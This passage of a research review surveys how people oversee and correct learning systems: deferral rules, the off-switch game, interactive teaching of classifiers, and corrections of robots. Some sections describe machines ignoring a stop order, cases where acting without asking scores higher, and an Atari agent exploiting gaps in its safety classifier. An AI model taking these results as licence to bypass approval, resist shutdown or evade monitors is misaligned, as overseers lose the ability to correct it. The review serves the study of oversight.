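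Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The formula allows no recovery during the session, and no one has fitted it to human reviewers. The result also requires a guard that can to some extent tell harmless actions from dangerous ones, because the benefit comes from sparing the reviewer harmless requests. If risk scores were random, escalating everything would be safest even under this formula, since a tired reviewer still catches one dangerous action in five and nobody catches those that go unreviewed.

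A further difficulty is that human error can only be measured against a correct answer. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer marked 45 as safe, and the pragmatic one marked 87. If people differ this much about acceptable risk, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts as correct before the deferral rule can compare error rates.

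### The off-switch game

In these models, a designer decides when the machine must defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that chooses for itself would do better by letting a person decide. The paper responds to an argument that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

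In their game, a machine is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U*, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine's objective is to maximise the value to the person, and it has three options. It can act at once and bypass her, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving her to allow it or switch the machine off. If π(*U*) is the probability that she allows an action worth *U*, the machine's incentive to wait is

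Δ = E[π(*U*)·*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the expected result of waiting, and the second is the better of the two options that leave her out.

Suppose an AI agent that helps run the forum could delete 400 accounts that look abandoned. There is a 0.7 probability that the moderator would be glad to have them gone, which makes the deletion worth +10, and a 0.3 probability that some of their owners are coming back, which makes it worth −20. Deleting the accounts immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly better than switching off. The value of waiting for the moderator's decision depends on how she judges the proposal.

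| The moderator's judgement | Approves a good deletion | Approves a bad deletion | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 7 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4.4 |
| Stops one bad deletion in ten | 97% | 90% | 1.39 |
| Approves 97% of requests regardless | 97% | 97% | 0.97 |

Waiting for the moderator who approves 97% of requests regardless is worse than acting unasked, because she only cancels 3% of actions that are worth 1 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the general reason. If her answer does not depend on *U*, waiting is a lottery between acting and switching off, which can't be better than the better of those two outcomes. Usage records show how closely real users of AI agents resemble this moderator.

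Her overall accuracy does not show this. Most proposals are good, so the moderator who approves 97% of them regardless of quality is right about 69% of the time. A moderator who was right only 60% of the time, but equally often on good and bad deletions, would make waiting worth 1.8. The difference comes from how the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a reviewer stops, compares with the share of good ones she blocks. If asking carries no penalty, even a low catch rate can justify asking, as the third row of the table shows.

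Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives if she always allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. In that case a refusal is evidence that the action was bad, so a machine whose objective is the person's interests loses nothing by accepting it. If the machine is certain of the action's value, it learns nothing from her answer, and any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason not to ask.

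When people make mistakes, a machine's incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it is and how closely the person's choices follow the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't recognise or respond to a fault, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the machine's choice.

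A machine that is overconfident about what people want is hard to correct, but designers can't fix this by making it as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident machine is of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified strengthened the machine's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

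### What the person cannot see

The result also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the first condition is necessary for the original results. In the forum example, if each interruption subtracted 4 units, asking the moderator who is right 80% of the time would yield only 0.4, and the agent would do better to act without asking. This penalty plays the same role as the review cost in the deferral rule.

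Garber and colleagues then drop the assumption that the person and the machine share the same knowledge. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only she knows the version. The machine has a piece of code that is equally likely to suit only version 1.0 or only version 2.0, and the machine knows which. Running code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on that version and −1 on version 2.0. Running code for version 2.0 is worth +5 on that version and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

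If the machine always asks but cannot tell her which code it has, her best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the machine runs old code without asking and waits for approval only when it has new code. So even when the person is perfectly rational and the machine shares her goals, the best arrangement sometimes has the machine act without asking her.

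If the machine could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two matching combinations, and always asking would yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. But they also found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, made the best policy defer less often. So when an approval request omits what the machine knows, asking the person can produce a worse result than letting the machine decide alone.

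### When the machine's estimates are wrong

A machine may be certain but mistaken, and so ignore an order to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is the true one. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function. When the person orders such a machine to stop, it correctly infers that the risky action is worth −50, but it carries on because it counts that loss as a large gain. This happens in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the expected value of the arrangement negative whatever the person does.

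Carey compares this with a machine hard-coded to obey a shutdown command regardless of its calculations. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. This protection fails if the machine can find a route that avoids the point where the shutdown command works. Carey concludes that it is safer to rely on one small, verified component than on the correctness of the machine's entire account of what people value. For the forum, that would mean a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the accounts without any input from the agent.

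The machine's model of the person may also be wrong. In the 400-account example, an agent that mistakes a careful moderator for one who approves everything will act without asking and get 1 instead of 4.4. An agent that makes the opposite mistake gets 0.97 instead of 1. With these numbers, underrating the moderator loses much more value than overrating her, which favours asking when in doubt as long as questions are little burden. But a machine with a good model of a fallible person has a reason to overrule her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli and colleagues that a machine acting on a person's inferred preferences can produce more value than one that follows her orders literally. That advantage disappears if the inference is wrong, which is when she most needs the machine to follow her orders.

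The reject option and learning to defer have a similar weakness, which is that the machine's confidence may not track its errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds can help when the estimates for one class are consistently off, for example if the filter's scores for threats are always too low, but not when a single unusual message gets a score close to 0.

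A designer cannot judge how serious this problem is from overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to bring both to 76% reliability. A gap like this could arise if one system's confidence is a better guide to its mistakes than the other's. In experiments with real reviewers, researchers have also tried routing cases by confidence.

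In the worked example of deferral, the filter's true error was 12% and deferring carried a penalty of 9 points. If the filter had estimated its error at 3%, it would have handled those messages itself, and the moderator would not have received them or any sign that they existed. She can discover such errors only by reading some of the messages that the filter did not defer.

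## Experiments with people teaching classifiers

When the moderator finds a message that the filter misjudged, she still has to turn that error into something the filter can learn from. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with classifiers, models that sort items into categories like her filter does.

### Choosing what the teacher sees

In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen proposed a cycle of training, viewing and correcting a classifier. Their program, Crayons, let a designer create a classifier for camera images by painting on them. To teach it to find a hand, the designer painted over some skin and some background, and Crayons showed how it would classify the remaining pixels. In their example, the first classifier mistook much of the skin for background. After a correction, the next one found most of the hand but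 also mistook some background for skin, so the designer painted again. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* explains that most programmers lacked the skills to build camera-based interfaces, and that Fails and Olsen had to modify standard learning algorithms to make Crayons respond quickly enough.

Crayons showed that the cycle could work, but *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a thesis that builds on it, points out that Crayons gave users no guidance on which pixels to label or when to stop.

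Experiments with CueFlik, a tool for reordering the results of a web image search, addressed both problems. The user marks pictures that do or don't fit a concept such as "pictures with quiet scenery", and CueFlik ranks the rest by how well they match. *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) summarises three experiments with it and reports which differences were statistically significant, but not how large.

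In the first experiment, some participants saw the whole ranked list and others saw only the best and worst matches. The second group taught better concepts, with fewer examples and in less time. Amershi and colleagues suggest that the full list drew people's attention to borderline pictures, and that labelling these taught CueFlik irrelevant details. Adding pictures selected by active learning made no significant difference, although in theory those pictures should have been the most informative.

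The drawback of the best and worst matches is that they closely resemble pictures the user has already labelled. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced them with a varied selection of likely matches and likely non-matches. Participants spent longer but taught better concepts. With every version of the tool, however, people tended to continue teaching past the point where their concept was best.

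The third experiment gave people a graph of the concept's estimated accuracy and a way to undo their changes. The graph made them spend more time without improving the result. One participant said, "I wanted the graph to go up". The graph showed how well CueFlik could predict the labels of the user's own examples, so a high score did not guarantee good results on other pictures. Undo was more useful. Participants used it in 68% of the tasks where it was available and ended with better concepts in the same amount of time, though they still went somewhat past the best point.

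### How people taught a robot a price

The car-price problems used earlier to explain the theory come from an experiment with 481 online workers in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*. The researchers randomly assigned people to choose every example themselves, to answer the algorithm's questions, or to choose a few examples and then answer questions. They left out 59 people who gave at least one wrong label. Among the rest, those who chose every example without any instruction in teaching did as follows:

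| Result | Price ceiling (38 people) | Price range (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the target with the fewest possible examples | 12 | 12 |
| Taught the target with more examples than necessary | 11 | 3 |
| Stopped before the robot could identify the target | 15 | 22 |

Having the algorithm take over after a few examples ensured that everyone finished. On average, people in this group gave 6.6 labels for the ceiling and 13.1 for the range, about half of the 14 and 26 that the algorithm needed by itself. The mixed arrangement did not make people better at choosing examples. Of the 38 people who taught the ceiling on their own, 20 started with the perfect pair, but eight of them then added more examples. In the mixed arrangement, 19 of 38 gave the perfect pair, and the algorithm stopped them there.

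Many of the poor choices came from wrong beliefs about the robot. Some people thought it needed a typical price from the middle of the range. Others gave it both the lowest and highest acceptable prices, although the robot was set up to learn only the highest. Even someone who taught the range perfectly said they had marked the limits and "hoped it figured it out".

The researchers also tried two ways of teaching people to teach. They showed people perfect examples for other prices, such as $20,000 and $20,001 for a ceiling of $20,000. For the price range only, they also tried a tutorial with three short quizzes on how each example narrows the possibilities. Both methods increased the share of people who taught perfectly, and the tutorial increased it more. Some people who saw only the examples appeared to copy the pattern without understanding it, which would not help them with a different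 kind of rule.

Counting labels exaggerates how much work a good teacher saves. In the price-range task, people gave 17.3 labels a minute when the algorithm chose the examples and 2.8 when they had to think of them, so both groups took about a minute in total. People also mislabelled 4% of the prices the algorithm chose, compared with 2.2% of those they entered themselves, perhaps because they paid less attention to the algorithm's choices. If such mistakes occur at random, someone who answers 26 questions has a 65% chance of ruling out the right answer with a wrong label, compared with 9% for someone who enters four examples.

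In *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models*, Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to explain a visual concept, such as a person playing tennis, to an imaginary learner called Pixie. A researcher spoke for Pixie. Participants began with general rules and added exceptions when they saw pictures that didn't fit. Eight said they had tried to adapt their explanations to what Pixie might understand. When asked what would have helped, participants mentioned knowing what Pixie could see and whether it was learning. Like the earlier role-play by Ramos, Ng and colleagues, the study did not test whether such teaching produces a better model.

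### Correcting the model's reasons

Seeing what a model has learned should be more useful if the teacher can also change it. Explanatory debugging applies this idea by showing the teacher which words led to a prediction and letting them correct those reasons as well as the label. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, credit the term to Kulesza and colleagues.

In an experiment with a prototype called EluciDebug, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to teach a program to separate messages about hockey from those about baseball. The program began with five labelled messages of each kind. Forty people saw the reasons for its predictions and could add or remove the words it used, or change their importance. The other 37 saw no reasons and could only label messages. The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high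 only if a classifier finds most of the items in a category and rarely includes wrong ones.

People who could edit the reasons labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 for those who could not, yet their classifiers scored higher (0.85 against 0.77). They also did better on a test of how the program worked (15.8 out of 24 against 10.4) and did not report more work.

Part of this advantage came from EluciDebug's limit on the words it used. To keep its explanations manageable, it started with only the ten most informative words and used more only if the user added them, which people who could only label were unable to do. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. For the same number of actions, they never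 did better than those of people who could edit the reasons. Explanatory debugging made each action more effective, but 30 minutes of plain labelling could still produce a more accurate classifier.

Letting users edit their profiles can also do harm. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues tested YourNews, a personalised news service whose users could view and edit the interest profile behind their recommendations. Users preferred having this control and trusted the system more. But according to the passage quoted in *Explicit vs. implicit data for news personalization* (2007), all the objective measures, including recommendation quality, were lower on average when users could edit their profiles. In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky gave the same warning after studying another news system with editable profiles. The two studies share an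 author and a university, so they are not fully independent.

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, found a mechanism that could explain such results. They gave each of 25 people with machine-learning experience a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to judge whether a review was positive or negative. Participants went through 56 words one at a time and decided whether the classifier should use each one. For each word, they saw examples of its use and the classifier's F1 scores with and without it, measured on another 100 reviews.

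By the end, the average score on those 100 reviews had risen from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that played no part in the decisions, it went from 0.774 to 0.763, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The improvement participants saw was limited to the reviews used for the feedback.

People relied on their sense of what a word means as well as on the displayed score. In a related experiment with 100 online workers, a word's emotional force influenced decisions about three times as much as its effect on the score. The experienced participants gave the two factors similar weights. People's sense of a word can be right about the language and still be a poor guide to what will help a classifier that already has more than 6,000 other words and phrases.

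Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations, varying the users' strategies, the algorithms and the data. One simulated user took the worst-misclassified document and changed the words the classifier relied on until the document was classified correctly. The changes were kept only if they passed a check on a small set of other documents, but they still didn't reliably improve performance on new documents. Similarly, if the moderator removes "school" from the list of harmless words after finding the threat about the son's school, the filter may catch that message but start hiding complaints about homework.

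The amount of data seems to matter. In the simulations, editing helped slightly with 500 documents for training and checking, and did slight harm with 5,000. EluciDebug began with ten labelled messages, which may be one reason editing looked so much better there. Its users could also add words, while Wu and colleagues' participants could only keep or remove what the classifier already had. Wu and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of editing, and suggest that people would contribute more by checking the quality of the training data and analysing errors.

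People may need help to find those errors. Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) built *AnchorViz*, a visual tool for exploring unlabelled data by meaning. In their studies, people using it found more errors than random sampling or uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases with the least certain predictions. Early in training, users also built classifiers comparable to those made with keyword search and uncertainty sampling, with fewer labels and features that applied more broadly. These results support the view of Simard and colleagues that a teacher's own searches can find gaps that an algorithm's queries miss.

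### Teaching with language models

The moderator can now write a prompt that describes a threat in ordinary language and have a language model check each message against it, instead of training a filter from scratch. A first version takes minutes to write, but she still has to find out how the model will apply it.

Lee and Kahng asked 16 university students in South Korea to write instructions for moderating comments on a campus forum and a restaurant-review site. Each student spent up to ten minutes with each of two tools. In the simpler tool, they edited the instructions and typed in comments to test them. The fuller tool generated test comments, including some for which the instructions were unclear. When the model misjudged a comment, the student gave a reason and labelled a few similar comments, and the tool proposed a revision to the instructions. The tool added all the labelled comments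 to a test set, so the student could check whether a new version made the model misjudge comments it had previously judged correctly.

Afterwards, the students labelled 20 real comments for each site, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's decisions under each student's final instructions. The F1 score was 0.69 with the fuller tool and 0.56 with the simpler one. Students collected about 14 test comments with the fuller tool and eight with the simpler one. In the fuller tool, 52% of the test comments revealed a mistake at some point, compared with 27% in the simpler one. Nine students put concrete examples in their instructions with the fuller tool, but only two did with the simpler one.

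A separate test with simulated users indicates that adding a reason and similar comments to a correction helps. Accuracy started at 40% and rose to 43% after one revision based only on a misjudged comment, compared with 50% when the revision also used a reason and similar comments. In another simulation, accuracy levelled off at about 59% after seven rounds. The single-comment revision resembles the local corrections that Wu and colleagues studied, which also did little for other cases.

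The experiment was short and small, and it used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, so the scores are weak evidence about stronger models. The way it measured success is more instructive. Lee and Kahng compared the classifier with what each student wanted, rather than with a standard set of labels as most experiments do, and so directly tested whether students could steer it.

Language models can also help people who teach with rules. In Snorkel, an earlier system, an expert writes labelling functions, short programs that each assign a label when a certain pattern appears. A statistical model then combines their often conflicting results into labels for the whole dataset. An expert can label thousands of items this way, but has to know how to program and think of the patterns.

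Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DALL*, compared Snorkel with labelling by hand and with their own system, DALL, whose users build labelling functions by selecting phrases instead of writing code. Active learning picks out doubtful items for users to check, and a language model suggests labels, phrases and new functions. The 36 participants all had a background in computer science and worked in four groups of nine. They first labelled 370 restaurant reviews by whether the opinion of the food was positive or negative.

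In the Snorkel group, accuracy rose quickly at first, then more slowly, perhaps because new functions overlapped with old ones. It ended clearly below the accuracy of hand labelling. One participant said that Snorkel required a new function for almost every case. The DALL group's final accuracy was similar to hand labelling's. On a second task with 10,000 tweets, people using DALL reached 85% accuracy much sooner than the other groups. Those who could reuse their functions from the restaurant reviews improved fastest.

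In a further experiment, 18 of the participants sorted news articles with different parts of DALL switched on. With labelling functions alone, accuracy levelled off because people kept seeing articles that their functions already covered. Accuracy was higher when active learning selected the articles to check, and higher still with the language model's suggestions.

These results are evidence that people labelled faster, but weaker evidence that they directed what the classifier learned, because the researchers measured accuracy against labels that came with the datasets. Participants reported that they could often follow the language model's suggestions and correct labels in batches. For restaurant reviews, the model's standard for a positive opinion is probably close to everyone's. But if the moderator accepts suggested rules for threats in the same way, the filter may apply the language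 model's definition of a threat instead of hers.

### When people feel in control but are not

Lee and Kahng also asked the students how much control they felt they had. The average rating was 5.9 out of 7 with the fuller tool and 5.3 with the simpler one, which Lee and Kahng describe as comparable. Yet with the simpler tool, four of the 16 students finished with instructions that produced the same decisions on the 20 comments as their starting instructions. Unless these students were happy with the original decisions, their editing had achieved nothing on those comments.

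Answers to more specific questions matched the results more closely. When asked whether the model reflected their adjustments, thirteen students rated the fuller tool 6 or 7, and six gave the simpler tool those ratings. Some of that difference may come from enthusiasm for a tool with more features, since everyone had tried both.

*Designing for the Human in the Loop* (Renner, 2020) reports an experiment with 178 people and an email classifier. Many of those who could not give feedback thought that the model would correct its own mistakes. A later experiment compared three ways of applying people's revisions to a topic model, which groups documents by the words they share. The methods differed in how faithfully they carried out a request, how much else they changed and how long they took, but not significantly in how much they improved the model's measured quality. Participants disliked slow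 updates most, followed by updates that did not do what they had asked.

People can easily see whether a model has carried out their request, and this seems to shape how much control they feel they have. But whether the request improved the model depends largely on cases they haven't looked at. YourNews users could see their edited profiles, and Wu and colleagues' participants saw their scores rise, but neither group could see the effect on new articles or reviews. People's sense of control didn't match their actual control over the model's direction when they got feedback on their own edits but had no independent check.

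The moderator could get such a check by labelling a fresh sample of messages after each change and comparing her labels with the filter's decisions. This would reveal common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If one message in a thousand is a threat like the one about the son's school, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. She would also need test messages written or generated for the purpose, and these can only cover the kinds of threat that a person has thought of or a language model has produced.

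## Experiments with people correcting robots and game-playing agents

The forum filter judges each message separately, so a mistake about one message does not affect the next. Each action a robot takes, however, changes the situation it faces next. If an arm tilts a memory card while pushing it into a computer's slot, its next movement starts from a tilted card. Teaching such a task therefore means shaping a sequence of actions.

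### Scoring, comparing, demonstrating and taking over

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the learner and scores its actions as they happen, using positive or negative points. The learner treats each score as a measure of how good its last action was in that situation, learns to predict the scores, and picks the action with the highest predicted score. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so when the learner makes many decisions a second, TAMER spreads each score over recent actions.

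The trainer can also compare examples of the learner's behaviour. In Christiano and colleagues' *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person sees pairs of short clips and picks the better one in each pair. As Kim, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, the program first fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the learner to earn as much of that reward as it can. The second step is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that lead to more reward. Developers also use comparisons to train language models.

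A third option is to demonstrate the task, for example by steering the arm with a hand controller, and have the robot imitate the recordings.

The trainer can also let the robot try the task and correct it. In the DAgger algorithm (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), an expert supplies the right action for situations that the learner itself has reached. *UniIntervene++* (2026) contrasts DAgger with two later versions. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides when to take control. ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on how new or risky the situation is, much like the deferral rules described earlier.

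### Scores that depend on progress

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same score whenever it occurs in the same situation. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The researchers had scripted the dog to perform badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and to take the same acceptable but roundabout route in every group in the third.

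People praised the first step of that third round only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. The same step received an average score of 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been acceptable, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

Trainers tend to praise an action less once the learner has mastered it. This is a sensible way to teach, but it can make TAMER unlearn the action, because TAMER treats the smaller score as evidence that the action is worth less. Suppose a robot's predicted score is 10 for staying still and 6 for moving forward. The trainer rewards it for staying with a single point, and the prediction for staying moves halfway towards 1, to 5.5. That is lower than the score for moving forward, so the praise for staying causes the robot to move. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect consistently in a small wheeled robot.

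Their own algorithm, COACH, treats a score as a judgement of how the action compares with the learner's usual behaviour. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the advantage:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and V is the total expected if the learner behaves as usual. As a good action becomes usual, its advantage, Q − V, shrinks to zero, just as a trainer praises an action less once the learner does it regularly. COACH makes an action more likely after any positive score, so weak praise doesn't cause the learner to unlearn it.

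The wheeled robot learned all five behaviours in the test with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simple ones but not the two that built on earlier lessons. The only trainer was one of the authors, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The comparison therefore demonstrates the fault in TAMER, but not how often it would affect ordinary users.

### Drifting away from the demonstrations

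Imitation has a different weakness. An expert demonstrating memory card insertion rarely tilts the card, so the recordings contain few tilted cards and few movements that straighten one. A robot that copies the expert will eventually make a small error, reach a situation it has no example of, and probably make a larger one.

This problem grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an error at each step and never recovers. It will spend an average of 4.9 steps off course in a 100-step task, but 18.8 in a 200-step task. If it could always recover within one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, credit interactive methods such as DAgger with making errors grow in proportion to the task's length instead of its square.

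Takeovers matter because the person straightens the card from wherever the robot has tilted it. The examples come from the robot's own failures, so the teacher doesn't have to predict those failures the way the moderator does when she searches for threats her filter might miss. The method still provides no examples of situations that never arise while someone is watching.

### Takeovers combined with practice

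*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human takeovers with reinforcement learning. For most tasks, an operator first gave 20 to 30 demonstrations and recorded examples of success and failure to train a classifier to recognise a finished task. The robot then practised, earning a reward only when the classifier detected success. The operator watched and took over with a 3D mouse when the robot got stuck or was heading for a situation it could not recover from. The program stored these takeovers with the demonstrations and drew half of each training batch from that store, so the operator's movements continued to influence training as the robot's own attempts accumulated.

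The researchers trained robots for 12 tasks, such as fitting computer parts and assembling a shelf, and tested each task 100 times. The robots succeeded every time. Training took one to two and a half hours per task, except for threading a timing belt over pulleys, which took six hours. Operators intervened often at first and hardly at all by the end of training. Robots trained by imitation alone, mostly using HG-DAgger with a matching number of attempts and takeovers, succeeded about 50% of the time on average and were slower.

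Two of the tasks allow a closer look at what the takeovers contributed:

| Training method | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Imitating demonstrations and takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% |
| Practice after 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% |
| Practice with 20 to 30 demonstrations and takeovers (HIL-SERL) | 100% | 100% |

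When the robot learned only by imitation, takeovers clearly helped with the memory card, but the difference on the dashboard could be due to chance. Takeovers helped much more when the robot also practised. A robot that is rewarded only for finishing the dashboard, and never finishes it, has almost nothing to learn from until somebody steers it to the right place. The robot didn't need takeovers when it could find success on its own. For example, after 200 demonstrations, practice alone was enough for it to flip an object in a pan every time.

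Luo and colleagues found that robots improved faster when operators took over to make specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. They warn against repeatedly steering a robot all the way to success early in training, because the program then overestimates how promising its situation was.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has applied a similar mixture to a general model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, RECAP. A second model estimates how far the robot is from finishing and uses this to mark each recorded action as good or bad for its situation, except that human corrections are always marked good. The main model trains on all the actions and their marks, and the robot then runs it with the mark set to "good".

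To teach the robot to assemble cardboard boxes, the company ran two rounds of data collection, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which operators took over at times. The robot then folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, and finished twice as many per hour as before. If the attempts with takeovers lasted ten minutes each, they would have occupied operators for 120 hours, far longer than any HIL-SERL task took.

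It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the takeovers. Amin and colleagues did not train a box-folding robot without takeovers, and their robots also improved at laundry without any. After two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, one robot folded a T-shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues see takeovers as a way to fix large mistakes and help a robot past points where it gets stuck, and they rely on practice to refine details such as speed. The same uncertainty applies to the company's March 2026 paper *RL Token*, in which Xu, Springenberg and colleagues raised success at inserting a screw from 20% to 65% within hours. A person judged whether each attempt had succeeded but did not have to correct the robot. Sergey Levine is an author of the papers on HIL-SERL, RECAP and RL Token, so their results are not fully independent confirmation of one another.

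### When the corrections are poor

RECAP treats every correction as good, which assumes that the person always knows better. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers compared each correction with the action of a program they had already trained to do the task well. The corrections were worse than both the program's actions and human demonstrations. Some corrections followed a different plan from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side.

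People also stepped in later than designers had assumed. Earlier simulated supervisors reacted to a single bad action, but these participants waited until the robot had made no progress for a while. This difference can affect the results of research that uses simulated people to save time. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms using simulated supervisors who reacted to stalled progress, and the order matched the ranking from real users. The ranking was less accurate when the simulated supervisors reacted to single bad actions.

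Their algorithm, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions a person took during a takeover. The bonus encourages the robot to try those actions, but whether it keeps them depends on the task's own reward. They report success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods. Others have reached similar designs. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), SiLRI, which also allows for poor corrections, reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needs. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) likewise does not assume that a correction is a good example.

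Discounting corrections makes robots more capable, but it can weaken a person's control over them. Suppose an operator steers the arm around a cup of coffee, but the reward only measures whether the card is in the slot. A program that treats the detour as a fallible hint may take the shorter path instead. For the correction to have a lasting effect, the reward has to include what the operator intended.

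Operators may also give better corrections if they can see what the robot plans to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), operators could inspect the robot's next planned movement and step in before it happened. Robots trained this way made far fewer unnecessary recovery movements than robots trained on corrections made after the mistake.

### Blocking catastrophes

Waiting for progress to stall is dangerous if a single action can do serious damage. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to block every such action while programs learned to play Atari games. For 4.5 hours, a human overseer, one of two members of the research team, watched each frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the program was about to take a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. A classifier then learned to imitate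 the overseer's decisions and took over the blocking for the next 12 to 24 hours, while the game ran at full speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

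Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties without blocking reduced the number but never brought the rate to zero. In Pong, this seems to be because the program forgot that catastrophes were bad. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move swung between one in a billion and three in ten. It had to cause occasional catastrophes to relearn to avoid them, which made permanent blocking necessary.

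Road Runner was harder because the program could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early version of the classifier prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the program learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier failed to recognise the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, so training was in effect a search for gaps in the classifier. The overseers had also made labelling mistakes. After 20 minutes of correcting these mistakes and a new round of training, the average death rate was 20 times lower.

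Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

time = (seconds per frame) × (frames per attempted catastrophe) × (catastrophes the classifier needs to see)

For Pong, the overseer's time came to 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If attempts had been that rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. This resembles Bainbridge's final irony, since oversight takes the most time when the program least needs it. For Montezuma's Revenge, where some ledges take a very long time to reach, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching.

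They had also chosen catastrophes that an overseer could prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. The method offers less protection against a mistake whose consequences appear hundreds of frames later.

### Teachers without technical training

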